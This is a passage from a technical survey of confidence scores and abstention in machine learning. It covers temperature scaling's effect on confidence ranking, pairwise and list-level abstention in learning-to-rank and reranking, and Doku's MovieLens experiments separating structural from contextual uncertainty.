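Some of that improvement may come from changes in accuracy rather than better sorting. An ensemble and a retrained network make different decisions from the original, and the average gap depends on accuracy as well as on order. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that it is hard to assign an improvement to one term. The temperature scaling result is easier to interpret, because dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which class comes first, so accuracy stays the same.

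### How temperature scaling changes the order

Temperature scaling can still change which cases pass the gate. If d_j is the chosen class's lead over rival class j, measured in logits, then:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d_j / T))

With two classes, the top class has only one rival, so the case with the larger lead has the higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more classes, changing the temperature can reverse which of two cases has the higher confidence, as in an example from Rabanser and Papernot.

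| Case | Lead over each rival | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 and 1 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second | 0.1 and 3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At a low temperature, confidence depends mostly on the nearest rival, which is very close in the second case. A high temperature gives more weight to distant rivals, and the second case has one far behind.

Temperature scaling swaps two cases in the confidence ranking whenever their confidence curves cross at a temperature between 1 and the fitted temperature. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two curves cross only at isolated temperatures, but a large test set has millions of pairs, so isolated crossings can still produce many swaps.

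Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, found a much larger effect on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They normalised the gap so that 0 is a perfect order and 1 is a random one. For the classifier EfficientNet-V2-XL, plain softmax confidence gave 0.440. Fitting the temperature for calibration, as is usual, reduced this to 0.351, and choosing the temperature that best sorted held-out images reduced it to 0.196. Using the top class's lead over the runner-up as the confidence gave 0.194 without any fitting.

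Their best method subtracts the average logit, divides by a measure of the logits' overall size, and uses the largest result as the confidence score. It reached 0.169. With plain softmax confidence, the model's error rate never fell below 5%, and it rose when the confidence threshold was strict. With the new score, the model could answer 55.3% of the images with a 2% error rate. The methods considerably improved 58 of 84 classifiers but did not help VGG16, an older network.

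### Binning throws away order

Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the bin's observed accuracy. With two bins for the ten files, the upper seven all get 0.71 and the lower three get 0.33. The scores are now calibrated on those files, but the clinic can no longer pick out the two files that originally scored highest, both of which were right. If it has to act on two files, it must choose them at random from the seven, with an expected accuracy of 71% instead of 100%.

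Binning can also help. If the bins match the four bands in the earlier example, each band's score becomes its own accuracy, which moves the 0.90 band to the top and removes the ranking error. Which effect is larger depends on whether the ranking errors lie between bins or within them. Rabanser's thesis lists both vector scaling, which adjusts the logits class by class, and a form of binning among the methods that can improve sorting. Rabanser's later paper with Papernot advises against both.

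One reason is the shortage of data for each class. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* points out that 25,000 ImageNet calibration images include only 25 per class, and that vector scaling overfits when there are many classes. It proposes treating calibration as a single yes-or-no problem for all classes together, which is whether the prediction is correct.

### Why two large studies disagree

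Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, concluded that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for catching errors. They mainly tested methods that change how a network learns. Mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels, and label smoothing trains it on targets slightly short of certainty. For a ResNet-110 on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, mixup reduced the calibration error from 4.14% to 2.97% but also lowered AUROC from 90.8% to 86.9%. Label smoothing lowered AUROC to 81.9% because it reduced the confidence of right answers so much that it overlapped more with the confidence of wrong ones.

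Mixup did less damage on CIFAR-100, where it lowered the same network's AUROC from 85.0% to 84.0%. Temperature scaling slightly hurt sorting, and even a temperature chosen on the test set barely improved it. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports similar harm from many methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of their 523 ImageNet models. The models that benefited tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, which raises confidence, while the exceptions tended to have one above 1, which lowers it.

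Rabanser and Papernot attribute the disagreement to the type of calibration. Label smoothing and mixup alter the network and can worsen the order of its scores. A strictly increasing rescaling of the final scores cannot change their order, while temperature scaling with many classes can improve or worsen it.

Whether temperature scaling raises or lowers confidence probably matters too. Zhu and colleagues describe modern networks as generally overconfident, and correcting overconfidence takes a temperature above 1, the range in which Galil and colleagues saw harm. Cattelan and Silva traced poor sorting on ImageNet mostly to underconfidence. They suspect label smoothing and mixup as causes because both are common in recent training recipes. If they are right, temperature scaling helped many of the models Galil and colleagues tested by partly undoing the damage that Zhu and colleagues measured.

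Training for calibration does not always spoil sorting. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trained three language models with a reward for calibrated confidence and then ranked questions by that confidence. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the share of right answers among the questions kept was 0.014 to 0.048 higher than with the best competing method.

### Can a second model predict the errors?

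Calibration only requires that average accuracy at each score match that score, so a perfectly calibrated score can still rank cases imperfectly. Suppose the clinic's software gives 0.8 to a large group of files, half typed and half handwritten, and is right on 95% of the typed files and 65% of the handwritten ones. The score is calibrated because the software is right on 80% of the group. But a gate that must act on half of the group will get 80% right if it chooses at random and 95% if it takes the typed files.

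Multicalibration rules this out by requiring confidence to match accuracy within many overlapping subgroups as well as overall. The subgroups can depend on features of the input, such as handwriting, or on the network's internal representation of it. A later section covers calibration for groups of people.

A practical test for ranking error of this kind is to train a second model to predict whether the first model's decision is right, then compare its squared error with that of the first model's own confidence. In the example, the confidence of 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.16. A second model that can recognise handwriting and predicts 0.95 or 0.65 averages 0.1375, an advantage of 0.0225. Rabanser and Papernot build on a theorem by Gollakota and colleagues, which shows that a second model can have a sizeable advantage only if multicalibration fails by a comparable amount.

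From this they derive that ranking error is at most √(2 × advantage) at every coverage. The error can exceed this limit when the gate is strict, because the proof divides by coverage at one step and then drops the divisor. Suppose a system gives its highest confidence, 0.5, to 2% of cases, of which half are certain to be right and half certain to be wrong. Its confidence is exact for all other cases, and the next 1% have a confidence of 0.4. A perfect second model has an advantage of 0.25 × 2%, or 0.005, so the limit is 10 percentage points. At 2% coverage the system is right 50% of the time, but acting on the cases certain to be right and the next 1% would give 70%, so the ranking error is 20 points.

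A valid limit on the ranking error is √(2 × advantage / φ), where the advantage is that of the best possible second model. If no second model can beat the system's own confidence, both limits are zero and there is no ranking error. But when the gate acts on very few cases, the valid limit can be large even if the advantage is small.

Rabanser and Papernot tried the test with a small network that took a ResNet-18's internal features as input and predicted its errors. On CIFAR-100, the small network gained a large advantage over softmax confidence as training went on, with or without temperature scaling, but almost none over self-adaptive training or ensembles. On photographs of 196 kinds of car, ensembles were the only method over which its advantage grew little. They report the change in advantage since the start of training, so the small network could have had an advantage from the beginning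 even where the line is flat.

When a second model does predict errors better, the operator can use its prediction as the confidence score. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares a learned confidence component, which had an AUROC of 0.88, with three simpler error predictors, which had 0.80. At a threshold of 0.5, the learned component kept 76% of the right answers with a selective accuracy of 95%. A linear predictor kept 75% of them with a selective accuracy of 91%, so it let through far more wrong answers.

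### When the numbers themselves matter

The average of a calibrated score above a threshold estimates selective accuracy, so an operator with a target accuracy can set the threshold without checking new decisions by hand. In the ten files, scores at or above 0.6 average 0.835, and the accuracy there is 0.833. Scores at or above 0.8 average 0.895, but the accuracy is only 0.75, so a clinic that relied on the average would expect about one error in ten and get one in four. With enough labelled past cases, the clinic can measure accuracy at each threshold directly and does not need calibration for this.

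Comparing the system with its fallback is harder without calibration. If clinicians are right on 70% of a certain kind of file and the software's calibrated score is 0.6, the file should go to a clinician. A score that only sorts files shows which to send first, but not how many. Chow's rule also requires calibration, since it compares the probability of an error with the penalty for a rejection.

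Some researchers therefore combine the two properties in one figure. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, chooses between versions of a confidence score by 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE). The weights are meant to favour sorting slightly while discouraging scores that collapse into a narrow range. But a constant score equal to the overall accuracy cannot sort cases, and it still gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.70. A score with an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.40 gets 0.69, although a clinic could use it unchanged to decide when to abstain and could often correct its scale with a few hundred past files.

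## Abstaining inside a ranking: pairs, lists and interventions

A ranking involves many decisions, whereas a patient file calls for one. Software that ranks 125 applicants for a job can withhold a judgment on which of two applicants is better, withhold the whole list from the recruiter, or leave the applicants in the order in which they applied. Depending on the choice, coverage and selective accuracy are calculated over pairs of applicants, job openings, or changes to the default order, respectively. A gate can score well on one of these units and still do little for the recruiter.

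### Which of two items is better

*Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (Ferrara, Bonchi and colleagues, 2025) treats each pair of items for the same query as a case. The query might be a job opening and the items two candidates. The ranker predicts that the first item is better, that the second is better, or that they tie. The conditional risk of a pair is the probability that this prediction is wrong. The operator fixes a target coverage, say 70% of pairs, and wants the highest selective accuracy at that coverage.

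The best rule is to withhold the riskiest pairs, up to the cap. Like the rule that Franc and colleagues proved best for classifiers, it withholds every pair above a risk cutoff and randomly withholds just enough of the pairs exactly at the cutoff to reach the target coverage. The proof assumes that a mistake is equally bad whichever item comes first, so the gate treats (A, B) and (B, A) alike.

The theorem uses true probabilities, which are unknown in practice, so the BALToR algorithm uses estimates instead. It needs a trained ranker that scores items individually and a set of past pairs, which can be unlabelled.

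1. Turn the two scores in each past pair into probabilities for the three answers.
2. Subtract the largest probability from 1 to get the pair's estimated risk.
3. Find the cutoff that the target share of past pairs falls below.
4. For a new pair, answer if its estimated risk is below the cutoff, and otherwise pass it to a person.

One way to do the first step is the Bradley–Terry model with ties. If the first item's score leads the second's by d, then:

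P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−d))

P(second is better) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

A tie gets the remaining probability. The constant θ depends on how common ties are. It equals 3 if half of all pairs tie, and the table uses that value.

| Lead d | First is better | Tie | Second is better | Risk of the best answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
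| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The riskiest pairs here are those with a lead of about 0.85, where "tie" and "first is better" are equally likely, rather than those with equal scores. With a cutoff of 0.52, the system calls the closest pairs ties, puts the first item ahead when its lead is above about 1, and withholds a decision on the pairs in between.

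Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on three collections of documents that people had graded for relevance: Web-30k (more than 30,000 web queries), MQ2007 (1,700 queries) and OHSUMED (106 medical queries). They ranked the documents with LambdaMART, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The table shows accuracy with the Bradley–Terry model. The figures for withheld pairs are calculated from the two columns before them.

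| Collection | All pairs | The 70% answered | The 30% withheld | Ties among answered pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MQ2007 | 67.9% | 70.6% | 61.6% | about 72% |
| Web-30k | 47.1% | 47.6% | 45.9% | about 46% |
| OHSUMED | 56.2% | 57.8% | 52.5% | about 59% |

Accuracy rose as coverage fell, and coverage on new data stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target. Random abstention left accuracy flat. A gate based on entropy, which measures how spread out the three probabilities are, behaved erratically. Entropy can put pairs in the wrong order. For example, a pair with probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 has an entropy of 1 bit, and a pair with 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 has 1.44 bits. An entropy gate therefore withholds a decision on the second pair first, although its most likely answer is right more often.

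The gains are small, though. On Web-30k the withheld pairs were barely harder than the answered ones, and on OHSUMED accuracy varied by about seven points between test folds, far more than the gain. If the last column counts the true relations, as Ferrara and colleagues' concern about class balance suggests, then calling every answered pair a tie would be right about 72% of the time on MQ2007 and 59% on OHSUMED, slightly more often than the ranker was. The theorem is sound, but these rankers' probabilities were poor.

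The workload is also a problem. A query with 125 documents has 7,750 pairs, so withholding 30% of them leaves a person with 2,325 comparisons to make. Ferrara and colleagues assume that this person makes them correctly, and they list human error for later work.

### When the other pairs give the answer away

A recruiter who learns that A is better than B and that B is better than C can infer that A is better than C. A gate that reports the first two comparisons and abstains on the third therefore withholds nothing, even though its coverage is calculated with one abstention in three.

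Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues, in *Predicting Partial Orders* (2010), argued that a ranker cannot decide pair by pair whether to abstain, because the result has to be a partial order, in which some items are incomparable but the remaining comparisons are consistent. Their method trains several rankers on random resamples of the training data and counts how many rank item a above item b. It keeps the comparisons whose support reaches a threshold α and adds those that follow from them. It uses the smallest α that leaves no cycles.

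Comparisons that pass the threshold can form a cycle. Suppose three rankers give the orders abc, bca and cab. Two of the three put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a. A threshold α of two thirds keeps all three comparisons, which contradict each other. Raising α removes the contradiction, but the system then abstains on all three pairs.

Adding the implied comparisons can also force the method to decide pairs that have little support from its rankers. Suppose that seven rankers out of ten put a above b, seven put b above c, and only five put a above c. The method outputs a, b, c in that order, which places a above c even though the rankers are evenly split on that pair. To withhold that pair, it would also have to withhold one of the others.

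Cheng and colleagues tested ensembles of ten rankers on 16 datasets, where the task was to rank positive cases above negative ones. Abstaining never made the remaining comparisons less accurate. On sonar signals, the share of correct comparisons rose from about 79% to 84%, but the system made only 57.5% of them. On a German credit dataset, accuracy rose from about 78% to 81%, with 74% of comparisons made.

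The problem disappears with certain probability models. *Label Ranking with Abstention* (2011) proves that a threshold of one half or more always gives a proper partial order if the pair probabilities come from a Mallows or Plackett–Luce model. A Mallows model makes rankings less likely the further they are from a central one, and a Plackett–Luce model gives each item a strength.

BALToR avoids most of this difficulty for a similar reason. It derives every pair's risk from one score per item, so if A's lead over B and B's lead over C are both large enough for an answer, A's lead over C is larger still. The same doesn't hold for ties. In the table above, with a cutoff of 0.52, the system calls A and B a tie and B and C a tie, each at a lead of 0.3, but withholds a decision on A and C, where the lead is 0.6. If ties mean equal relevance grades, the first two answers imply that A and C are also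 tied.

### Errors near the top cost more

Pair accuracy counts every pair equally, but people look mostly at the top of a list. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search quality, credits a relevant document at rank k with 1/log₂(k + 1). The credit is 1 at rank 1, 0.631 at rank 2, 0.301 at rank 9 and 0.289 at rank 10. Putting an irrelevant document above a relevant one lowers DCG by 0.369 at ranks 1 and 2, but by only about 0.012 at ranks 9 and 10.

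Suppose a reviewer has time to check one pair per query. The top two documents have a 20% chance of being in the wrong order, and the documents at ranks 9 and 10 have a 45% chance. The rule that maximizes pair accuracy sends the reviewer the lower pair. If only one document in each pair is relevant, checking the lower pair saves an expected 0.45 × 0.012 ≈ 0.005 in DCG, while checking the top pair would save 0.20 × 0.369 ≈ 0.074, almost fourteen times as much.

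In a ranking of 125 documents, 85% of all pairs lie entirely below rank 10, so a gate can raise pair accuracy by withholding thousands of these comparisons without anyone noticing.

The theorem doesn't cover the obvious remedy, which is to multiply each pair's risk by how much swapping its items would harm the ranking. The theorem allows any symmetric loss, so it can weight some errors more than others, but that loss depends only on the two items, and their ranks depend on everything else in the list. Ferrara and colleagues leave abstention on whole lists to future work.

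### Returning no list

In many search engines, a fast retriever picks candidate documents and a slower, more accurate reranker puts them in order. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Reranking*, attach a single confidence score to each reranked list and return nothing if the score is too low. They calculate the confidence score only from the reranker's relevance scores, so the method also works with a commercial reranker whose inner workings are hidden.

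Three of their confidence scores need no training: the highest relevance score, the standard deviation of the scores, and the lead of the first document over the second. A list with scores of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 gets higher confidence than one with 0.62, 0.21 and 0.19 on the first measure, but lower confidence on the other two. The fourth is a linear formula, fitted to queries with known answers, that predicts the quality of the list from all of its scores.

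The tests covered 22 models on six datasets in English, French and Chinese, with ten candidate documents per query. Quality was measured by average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. The table gives the share of the possible improvement that each score achieved, where 0% means no better than random abstention and 100% means always withholding the worst lists.

| Dataset | Highest score | Standard deviation | Lead over second | Fitted formula |
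| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciDocs | 49.2% | 58.7% | 4.7% | 65.4% |
| AskUbuntu | 24.1% | 16.2% | 7.3% | 22.0% |
| StackOverflow | 20.7% | 24.6% | 35.7% | 42.6% |
| mMARCO | 30.1% | 31.0% | 39.4% | 34.0% |
| Average of all six | 27.5% | 28.5% | 21.5% | 37.4% |

No simple score is best on every dataset. The gap between the scores of the top two documents works best on mMARCO but is nearly useless on SciDocs, probably because several documents there can be relevant to the same query. A small gap may then mean that both documents are good.

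The fitted formula needed about 38 labelled queries on average to outperform the standard deviation, and between 9 and 80 on individual datasets. When fitted on one dataset and tested on the others, it did slightly worse than the standard deviation, at 27.8% against 30.4%. Abstention worked better with better rerankers, with a correlation of 0.73 across models and datasets, so it helps least with the rerankers that produce the worst lists.

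Later work found that the highest score is a less useful guide to abstention on harder queries. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) tested 11 retrievers on BRIGHT, a set of 1,384 queries that take reasoning to match with the right documents, and then had a system answer the queries from the results. With no abstention, 63.5% of the answers were right. Answering only the 10% of queries with the highest top scores raised this to just 65.8%, and lowered accuracy for several retrievers. On another benchmark of this kind, some retrievers' top scores had almost no correlation with the quality of the results, while measures based on gaps between scores reached correlations of up to 0.40.

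*Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) therefore uses the whole distribution of scores. Its questions require linking several documents, and its features include the top score, its lead over the second, the entropy of the scores, and "lift", which is the top score divided by the average of the top fifty scores. All of these are available as soon as the search finishes.

### Reordering only some lists

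A search engine can usually abstain from reranking and still return results, because its first stage has already produced an order. *Adaptive Re-Ranking* (2026) compares BM25, a long-established method that scores documents by the query words they contain, with two neural rerankers. For the query "What is 'Meat Glue'?", BM25's order had a utility score of 0.70, while the rerankers' orders had 0.34 and 0.30. For "How can I rule the world?", BM25's order had 0.29 and the rerankers' had 0.98 and 0.95.

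How much reranking helps depends on the default ranking as well as the reranker. *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026) kept a reranker fixed and replaced BM25 with a stronger retriever, which sharply reduced the reranker's benefit. After an operator upgrades the first-stage retriever, the old threshold for reranking will therefore probably be wrong, even if the reranker's confidence has not changed.

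*Per-Query Gating of LLM Rerankers for Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) measures how often reranking can be skipped. On the MuSiQue dataset, reranking every query raised the share of queries with a hit in the top ten from 78.2% to 80.7%. Reranking gained 13 hits and lost none, so a perfect gate could have skipped it for all but about 2.5% of queries. The learned gate skipped it for 45.1% and lost no hits. On 2Wiki, the gate skipped 36.5% of queries and lost 0.81 percentage points.

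Reranking can also do harm. On 2Wiki, when only the first result counted, it raised the hit rate from 13.9% to 48.7%, gaining 221 hits but losing 50 that the default order had. A gate that kept the default order for those 50 queries would do better than reranking everything. Identifying them is much harder than saving money by skipping reranking on queries where the two orders do equally well.

Attempts to choose a ranker for each query from signs of query difficulty have had mixed results. *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (2025) tested this with BM25 and other rankers. In one setup, the selector chose the same ranker every time, but on the ROBUST collection, a trained selector beat each single ranker. In one comparison, even a perfect selector scored only slightly higher than BM25 with query expansion, which adds related words to every query.

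The gate can also apply to part of a list. *Margin-Gated Cascade Reranking* (2026) sorts candidates with a lightweight model and rescales the top ten scores to run from 0 to 1. Starting from the second document, it looks for the first drop of more than 0.1, and a stronger model then reorders only the documents above that drop. If the scores begin 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the stronger model reorders the first three documents and the rest keep their places. The rule takes a large gap as a sign that the lightweight model is confident in its order across the gap, so no document can move up past it.

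*Optimal Re-Ranking Depth* (2026) predicts for each query how far down the list the reranker should go. The optimal depth is the shallowest one that reaches the best DCG over the top ten. The predictions cut the average depth to a third and improved the results. Going deeper can hurt because it gives the reranker more chances to promote a bad document.

None of these gates can recover a document that the first stage missed, because the reranker's confidence applies only to the documents it receives. *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* reports that a popularity ranking easily beat a personalised pipeline, and suggests that one reason is that the popularity ranking covered every film while the pipeline's first stage searched only a biased subset.

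### A high score is not high confidence

In a recommender or an ad auction, the decision that may be withheld is usually an intervention, such as promoting a film or raising a bid. The system already has a score for each candidate, but that score doesn't measure how confident the system should be in it. Suppose an advertiser estimates a 2% chance of a purchase for each of two visitors, using data from 50,000 similar visitors for the first and 50 for the second. The standard error is about 0.06 percentage points for the first estimate and 2 points for the second. The advertiser therefore has good reason to bid low for the first visitor, but its identical score for the second is close to a guess.

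Doku's tests on online shopping show the difference by comparing conversion, the share of sessions that ended in a purchase, across confidence tiers.

| Dataset | Test sessions | Low tier | Middle tier | High tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RetailRocket | 20,000 | empty | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Criteo | 844,059 | 4.79% | 7.56% | 14.48% |
| Yoochoose | 150,000 | 1.73% | 3.40% | 11.57% |

Purchase rates rise with the tier in all three datasets, which Doku takes as evidence that there are no inversion zones and that gating is safe.

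For RetailRocket, the tiers came from IntentLens, a pipeline that infers a shopper's intent, such as buying a gift, and is more confident when one intent stands out. Doku compared it with a baseline that used only session length. The longest 30% of sessions had a purchase rate of 10.24%, 4.65 times that of the baseline's middle tier. IntentLens had a ratio of 4.89 and placed 80% of sessions in its high tier. Doku concludes that IntentLens separates sessions about as well while withholding far fewer of them.

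That comparison is unfair to session length, because an operator can lower the length threshold to cover more sessions. The longest 30% of sessions contained about 614 of the 740 purchases, and IntentLens's high tier contained about 704. To match it at 80% coverage, a session-length gate would have to include 90 more purchases from another 10,000 sessions. The remaining 14,000 sessions contained about 126 purchases, so a random 10,000 of them would contain about 90 on average. The longest 10,000 would probably contain more, since the baseline's purchase rates rose with session length throughout. On these figures, session length alone was probably at least as good a gate as the learned pipeline.

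Doku also reports a correlation of 3.47 × 10⁻¹⁸ between IntentLens's confidence and the items' relevance scores, as a sign that the gate adds new information. Two unrelated quantities measured on 20,000 sessions would normally have a correlation of around ±0.007. A value this close to zero more likely results from how the scores were constructed or normalised, in which case it is no evidence about the gate.

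### What the purchase rates leave out

On Criteo and Yoochoose, the confidence score was the output of a logistic regression that Doku trained to predict purchases. It used seven features of a session on Criteo, such as the numbers of ads shown and clicked, and five on Yoochoose, such as the number of clicks and the share of repeat views. So the test showed that sessions with a higher predicted chance of a purchase ended in one more often. Any model with some skill at predicting purchases should pass this test.

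The same applies to the inversion on Criteo, which disappeared when this regression replaced the hand-set weights. Doku concludes that a better model can repair an inversion, but the regression learned from the outcome that defines the tiers, so it was bound to sort purchases better than guessed weights.

Whether the gate withheld the wrong decisions depends on what counts as a right decision. If the decision is a forecast of whether the visitor will buy, "no purchase" is the best single forecast for every tier, because most visitors in each tier bought nothing. On Yoochoose it is right for 98.3% of the low tier, 96.6% of the middle tier and 88.4% of the high tier, and on Criteo for 95.2%, 92.4% and 85.5%. By this measure accuracy falls as the score rises, so a gate that acts only on high scores keeps the forecasts that are most often wrong.

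Suppose instead that the decision is to show a personalised advertisement, and that it is right if it causes an extra purchase. Each tier has 1,000 visitors. In the high tier, 116 buy after a personalised advertisement and 112 would have bought after an ordinary one. In the low tier, the numbers are 17 and 7. The personalised advertisement therefore causes ten extra purchases in the low tier and only four in the high tier. Gating on the predicted chance of a purchase would direct the money to the high tier, where it produces fewer extra purchases.

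Real visitors may not behave like this, and the people most likely to buy may also be the easiest to persuade. Purchase rates alone cannot show whether this is so, because each session records the outcome under only one treatment. Doku evaluated only on past data and describes a randomised online experiment as the ultimate test. The experiment would have to randomly assign visitors with similar scores to the intervention or the default, and compare the results at both low and high scores.

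## Missing data, a changing world and unfamiliar inputs

A confidence score that ranks past cases well may rank new ones badly, depending partly on why the system makes mistakes. A film service may misjudge a user because they have rated only two films, or because their taste has changed since they rated four hundred. A confidence score based on the number of ratings detects only the first problem.

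### Too few observations or missing conditions

Doku writes the outcome that a system tries to predict as a sum of three parts:

Y(x, t) = f(x) + g(x, t) + ε

Here x is the case and t is its context, meaning the time and any circumstances missing from the system's data. The stable part f(x) might be a user's general taste in films. The part g(x, t) varies with context, such as the user's mood or the season, and ε is noise.

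Structural uncertainty comes from having too few observations to estimate f(x), as with new users, new films and rare diagnoses. Contextual uncertainty comes from g(x, t), for example when tastes drift or an insurer changes its policy. A count of past observations should reveal structural uncertainty, but it does not reveal contextual uncertainty.

Doku bases two empirical hypotheses on this distinction, and does not present them as consequences of the Confidence Gate Theorem. If structural uncertainty dominates, a gate that uses observation counts should improve decisions steadily as the threshold rises. If contextual uncertainty dominates, ranking cases by count should put them in the wrong order, and withholding some of them may increase the error. The first hypothesis assumes that more observations give a better estimate of f, and that g is unrelated to the number of observations.

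The claim about contextual uncertainty does not follow from the formula. Suppose the service predicts a user's next rating as the average of their n past ratings, and the noise in each rating has variance 1. The expected squared error is 1 from the noise in the new rating, plus 1/n from the error in the average, plus the variance of any change in taste.

| Change in taste (variance) | User with 4 ratings | User with 100 ratings |
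| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| 2 for both users | 3.25 | 3.01 |
| 0.5, only for the user with 100 ratings | 1.25 | 1.51 |

A large change that affects both users equally makes the count less useful, but the user with more ratings is still the safer choice. Ranking the users by count is wrong only in the last row, where the user with more ratings has changed more. So a gate based on counts does harm when contextual uncertainty is greater for the cases with more data, whatever its overall level.

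### Three splits of 100,000 film ratings

Doku tested the hypotheses on MovieLens 100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings. The model was a matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film by ten numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two sets of numbers match. Doku separated training data from test data in three ways:

- The new-user split holds out every rating by certain users.
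- The new-film split holds out every rating of certain films.
- The time split trains the model on early ratings and tests it on 20,000 later ones.

On the time split, the confidence score was again based on the smaller of the user's and the film's rating counts, as described earlier. New users all have a count of zero, so the score for them was the film's count instead, and for new films it was the user's count.

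A predicted rating is almost never exactly right, so Doku measured the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The number of correct "likes" would have depended heavily on how a like was defined. On the time split, the model made 1.28 false positives for each false negative if a like meant at least 3.5 stars, but only 0.13 if it meant at least 4.

The table shows the error on the remaining ratings after withholding those with the lowest confidence. The last column shows the error after withholding ratings at random.

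| Share withheld | New users | New films | Later ratings | Later ratings, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.068 | 1.027 | 1.027 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.067 | 1.023 | 1.028 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.063 | 1.021 | 1.026 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.063 | 1.028 | 1.024 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.062 | 1.034 | 1.025 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.062 | 1.035 | 1.028 |

For new users, the error fell at every step. Half of the improvement came from withholding the 5% of ratings that were for the films with the fewest ratings. The reported errors imply that the model's error on that 5% was about 1.4.

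For new films, the error barely changed, and it rose by 0.0001 at the last step. The gate did no harm there, but it was of little use. Predicting each user's own average gave an error of 1.039 over all the new-film ratings, lower than the model's error on the three quarters it was most confident about.

On the later ratings, withholding the lowest counts helped up to 10% and then hurt. At 25%, the error was higher than with either no abstention or random abstention.

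Squared errors average in the same way as accuracies, so we can work out the mean squared error in each withheld band. It was about 1.08 for the 10% of later ratings with the lowest counts, 0.91 for the next 10%, and 1.03 for the remaining 80%. The second band is an inversion zone because the model predicted it better than the ratings with higher counts.

Doku's explanation is that counts cannot identify well-observed users and films for which preferences have changed. That would account for a flat curve, but for the error to rise, ratings with moderately low counts must have been easier to predict than those with high counts. The experiment doesn't show why, because it didn't measure changes in taste.

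### Replacing the count

Other confidence signals did better on the later ratings. Doku tried the following:

- Ensemble disagreement comes from training five factorisation models from different random starting points. Confidence is low where their predictions differ.
- Recency uses the time since the user's and the film's last ratings, and the pace at which ratings arrive.
- Predicted error comes from a logistic regression that learns which predictions tend to have large errors.
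- Two further models combine recency with counts, one by logistic regression and one by boosted decision trees.

| Signal | None withheld | 10% withheld | 25% withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |
| Predicted error | 1.027 | 1.022 | 1.016 |
| Recency | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |
| Counts and recency, boosted trees | 1.027 | 1.033 | 1.032 |
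| Counts | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Counts and recency, logistic regression | 1.027 | 1.035 | 1.043 |

The ensemble's success casts some doubt on the idea that contextual uncertainty dominates this split. All five models learned from the same early ratings, so their disagreement contains no direct information about how people's tastes later changed. It still sorted the later ratings better than recency did. Perhaps much of the error came from sparse data, which a count measures only crudely. Doku suggests instead that models disagree on cases that are hard to predict, whatever the reason.

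The time split also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who joined after the cutoff is a new user, not one whose taste has changed, and Doku doesn't report how many of the later ratings came from new users.

Combining counts with recency gave worse results than random abstention. Doku found that the count was the most important feature in the boosted trees, with 43% of the total importance, and argues that it masked the recency signal. If that were the only problem, the combined models should have done about as well as counts alone, but at 10% abstention they did much worse (1.033 and 1.035, compared with 1.021). They must have learned a relation between counts and errors that did not hold for the later ratings. If they learned it from errors on the training ratings, one possible cause is overfitting. A factorisation model can fit a user with five ratings almost perfectly, which would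 make predictions for users with short histories look accurate.

### New thresholds on the old order

An operator who suspects that the world has changed might keep the confidence score and update the threshold. Doku tested this by dividing the later ratings into four consecutive blocks of 5,000. For each block after the first, Doku applied the recalibration procedure described earlier to the preceding block, merging inverted bands and setting the threshold again.

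| Error with 15% withheld | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed thresholds | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.020 | 1.040 |
| Updated thresholds | 1.042 | 1.025 | 1.020 | 1.040 |
| No abstention | 1.030 | 1.015 | 1.016 | 1.047 |

Doku reports that updating the thresholds raised the average error from 1.028 to 1.032. The whole difference comes from the first block, where the two methods should have given the same result because there was no earlier block to update from. Over the other three blocks, the averages are within 0.001 of each other. Updating probably had no effect on the error.

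That is still a negative result, and the reason is convincing. The procedure assumes that the score ranks cases roughly correctly and that only the cutoff is out of date. Neither a new cutoff nor a strictly increasing rescaling can fix a wrong ranking, because neither reorders cases. In blocks 2 and 3, abstaining with either method gave a higher error than not abstaining.

### Learning to spot exceptions

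Some systems instead train a classifier to recognise "exceptions", unusual cases on which the main model is likely to be badly wrong. Doku defined an exception as a rating whose prediction error was among the largest 5% in the training data, and trained a logistic regression to identify exceptions from the predicted rating, its square and the rating counts.

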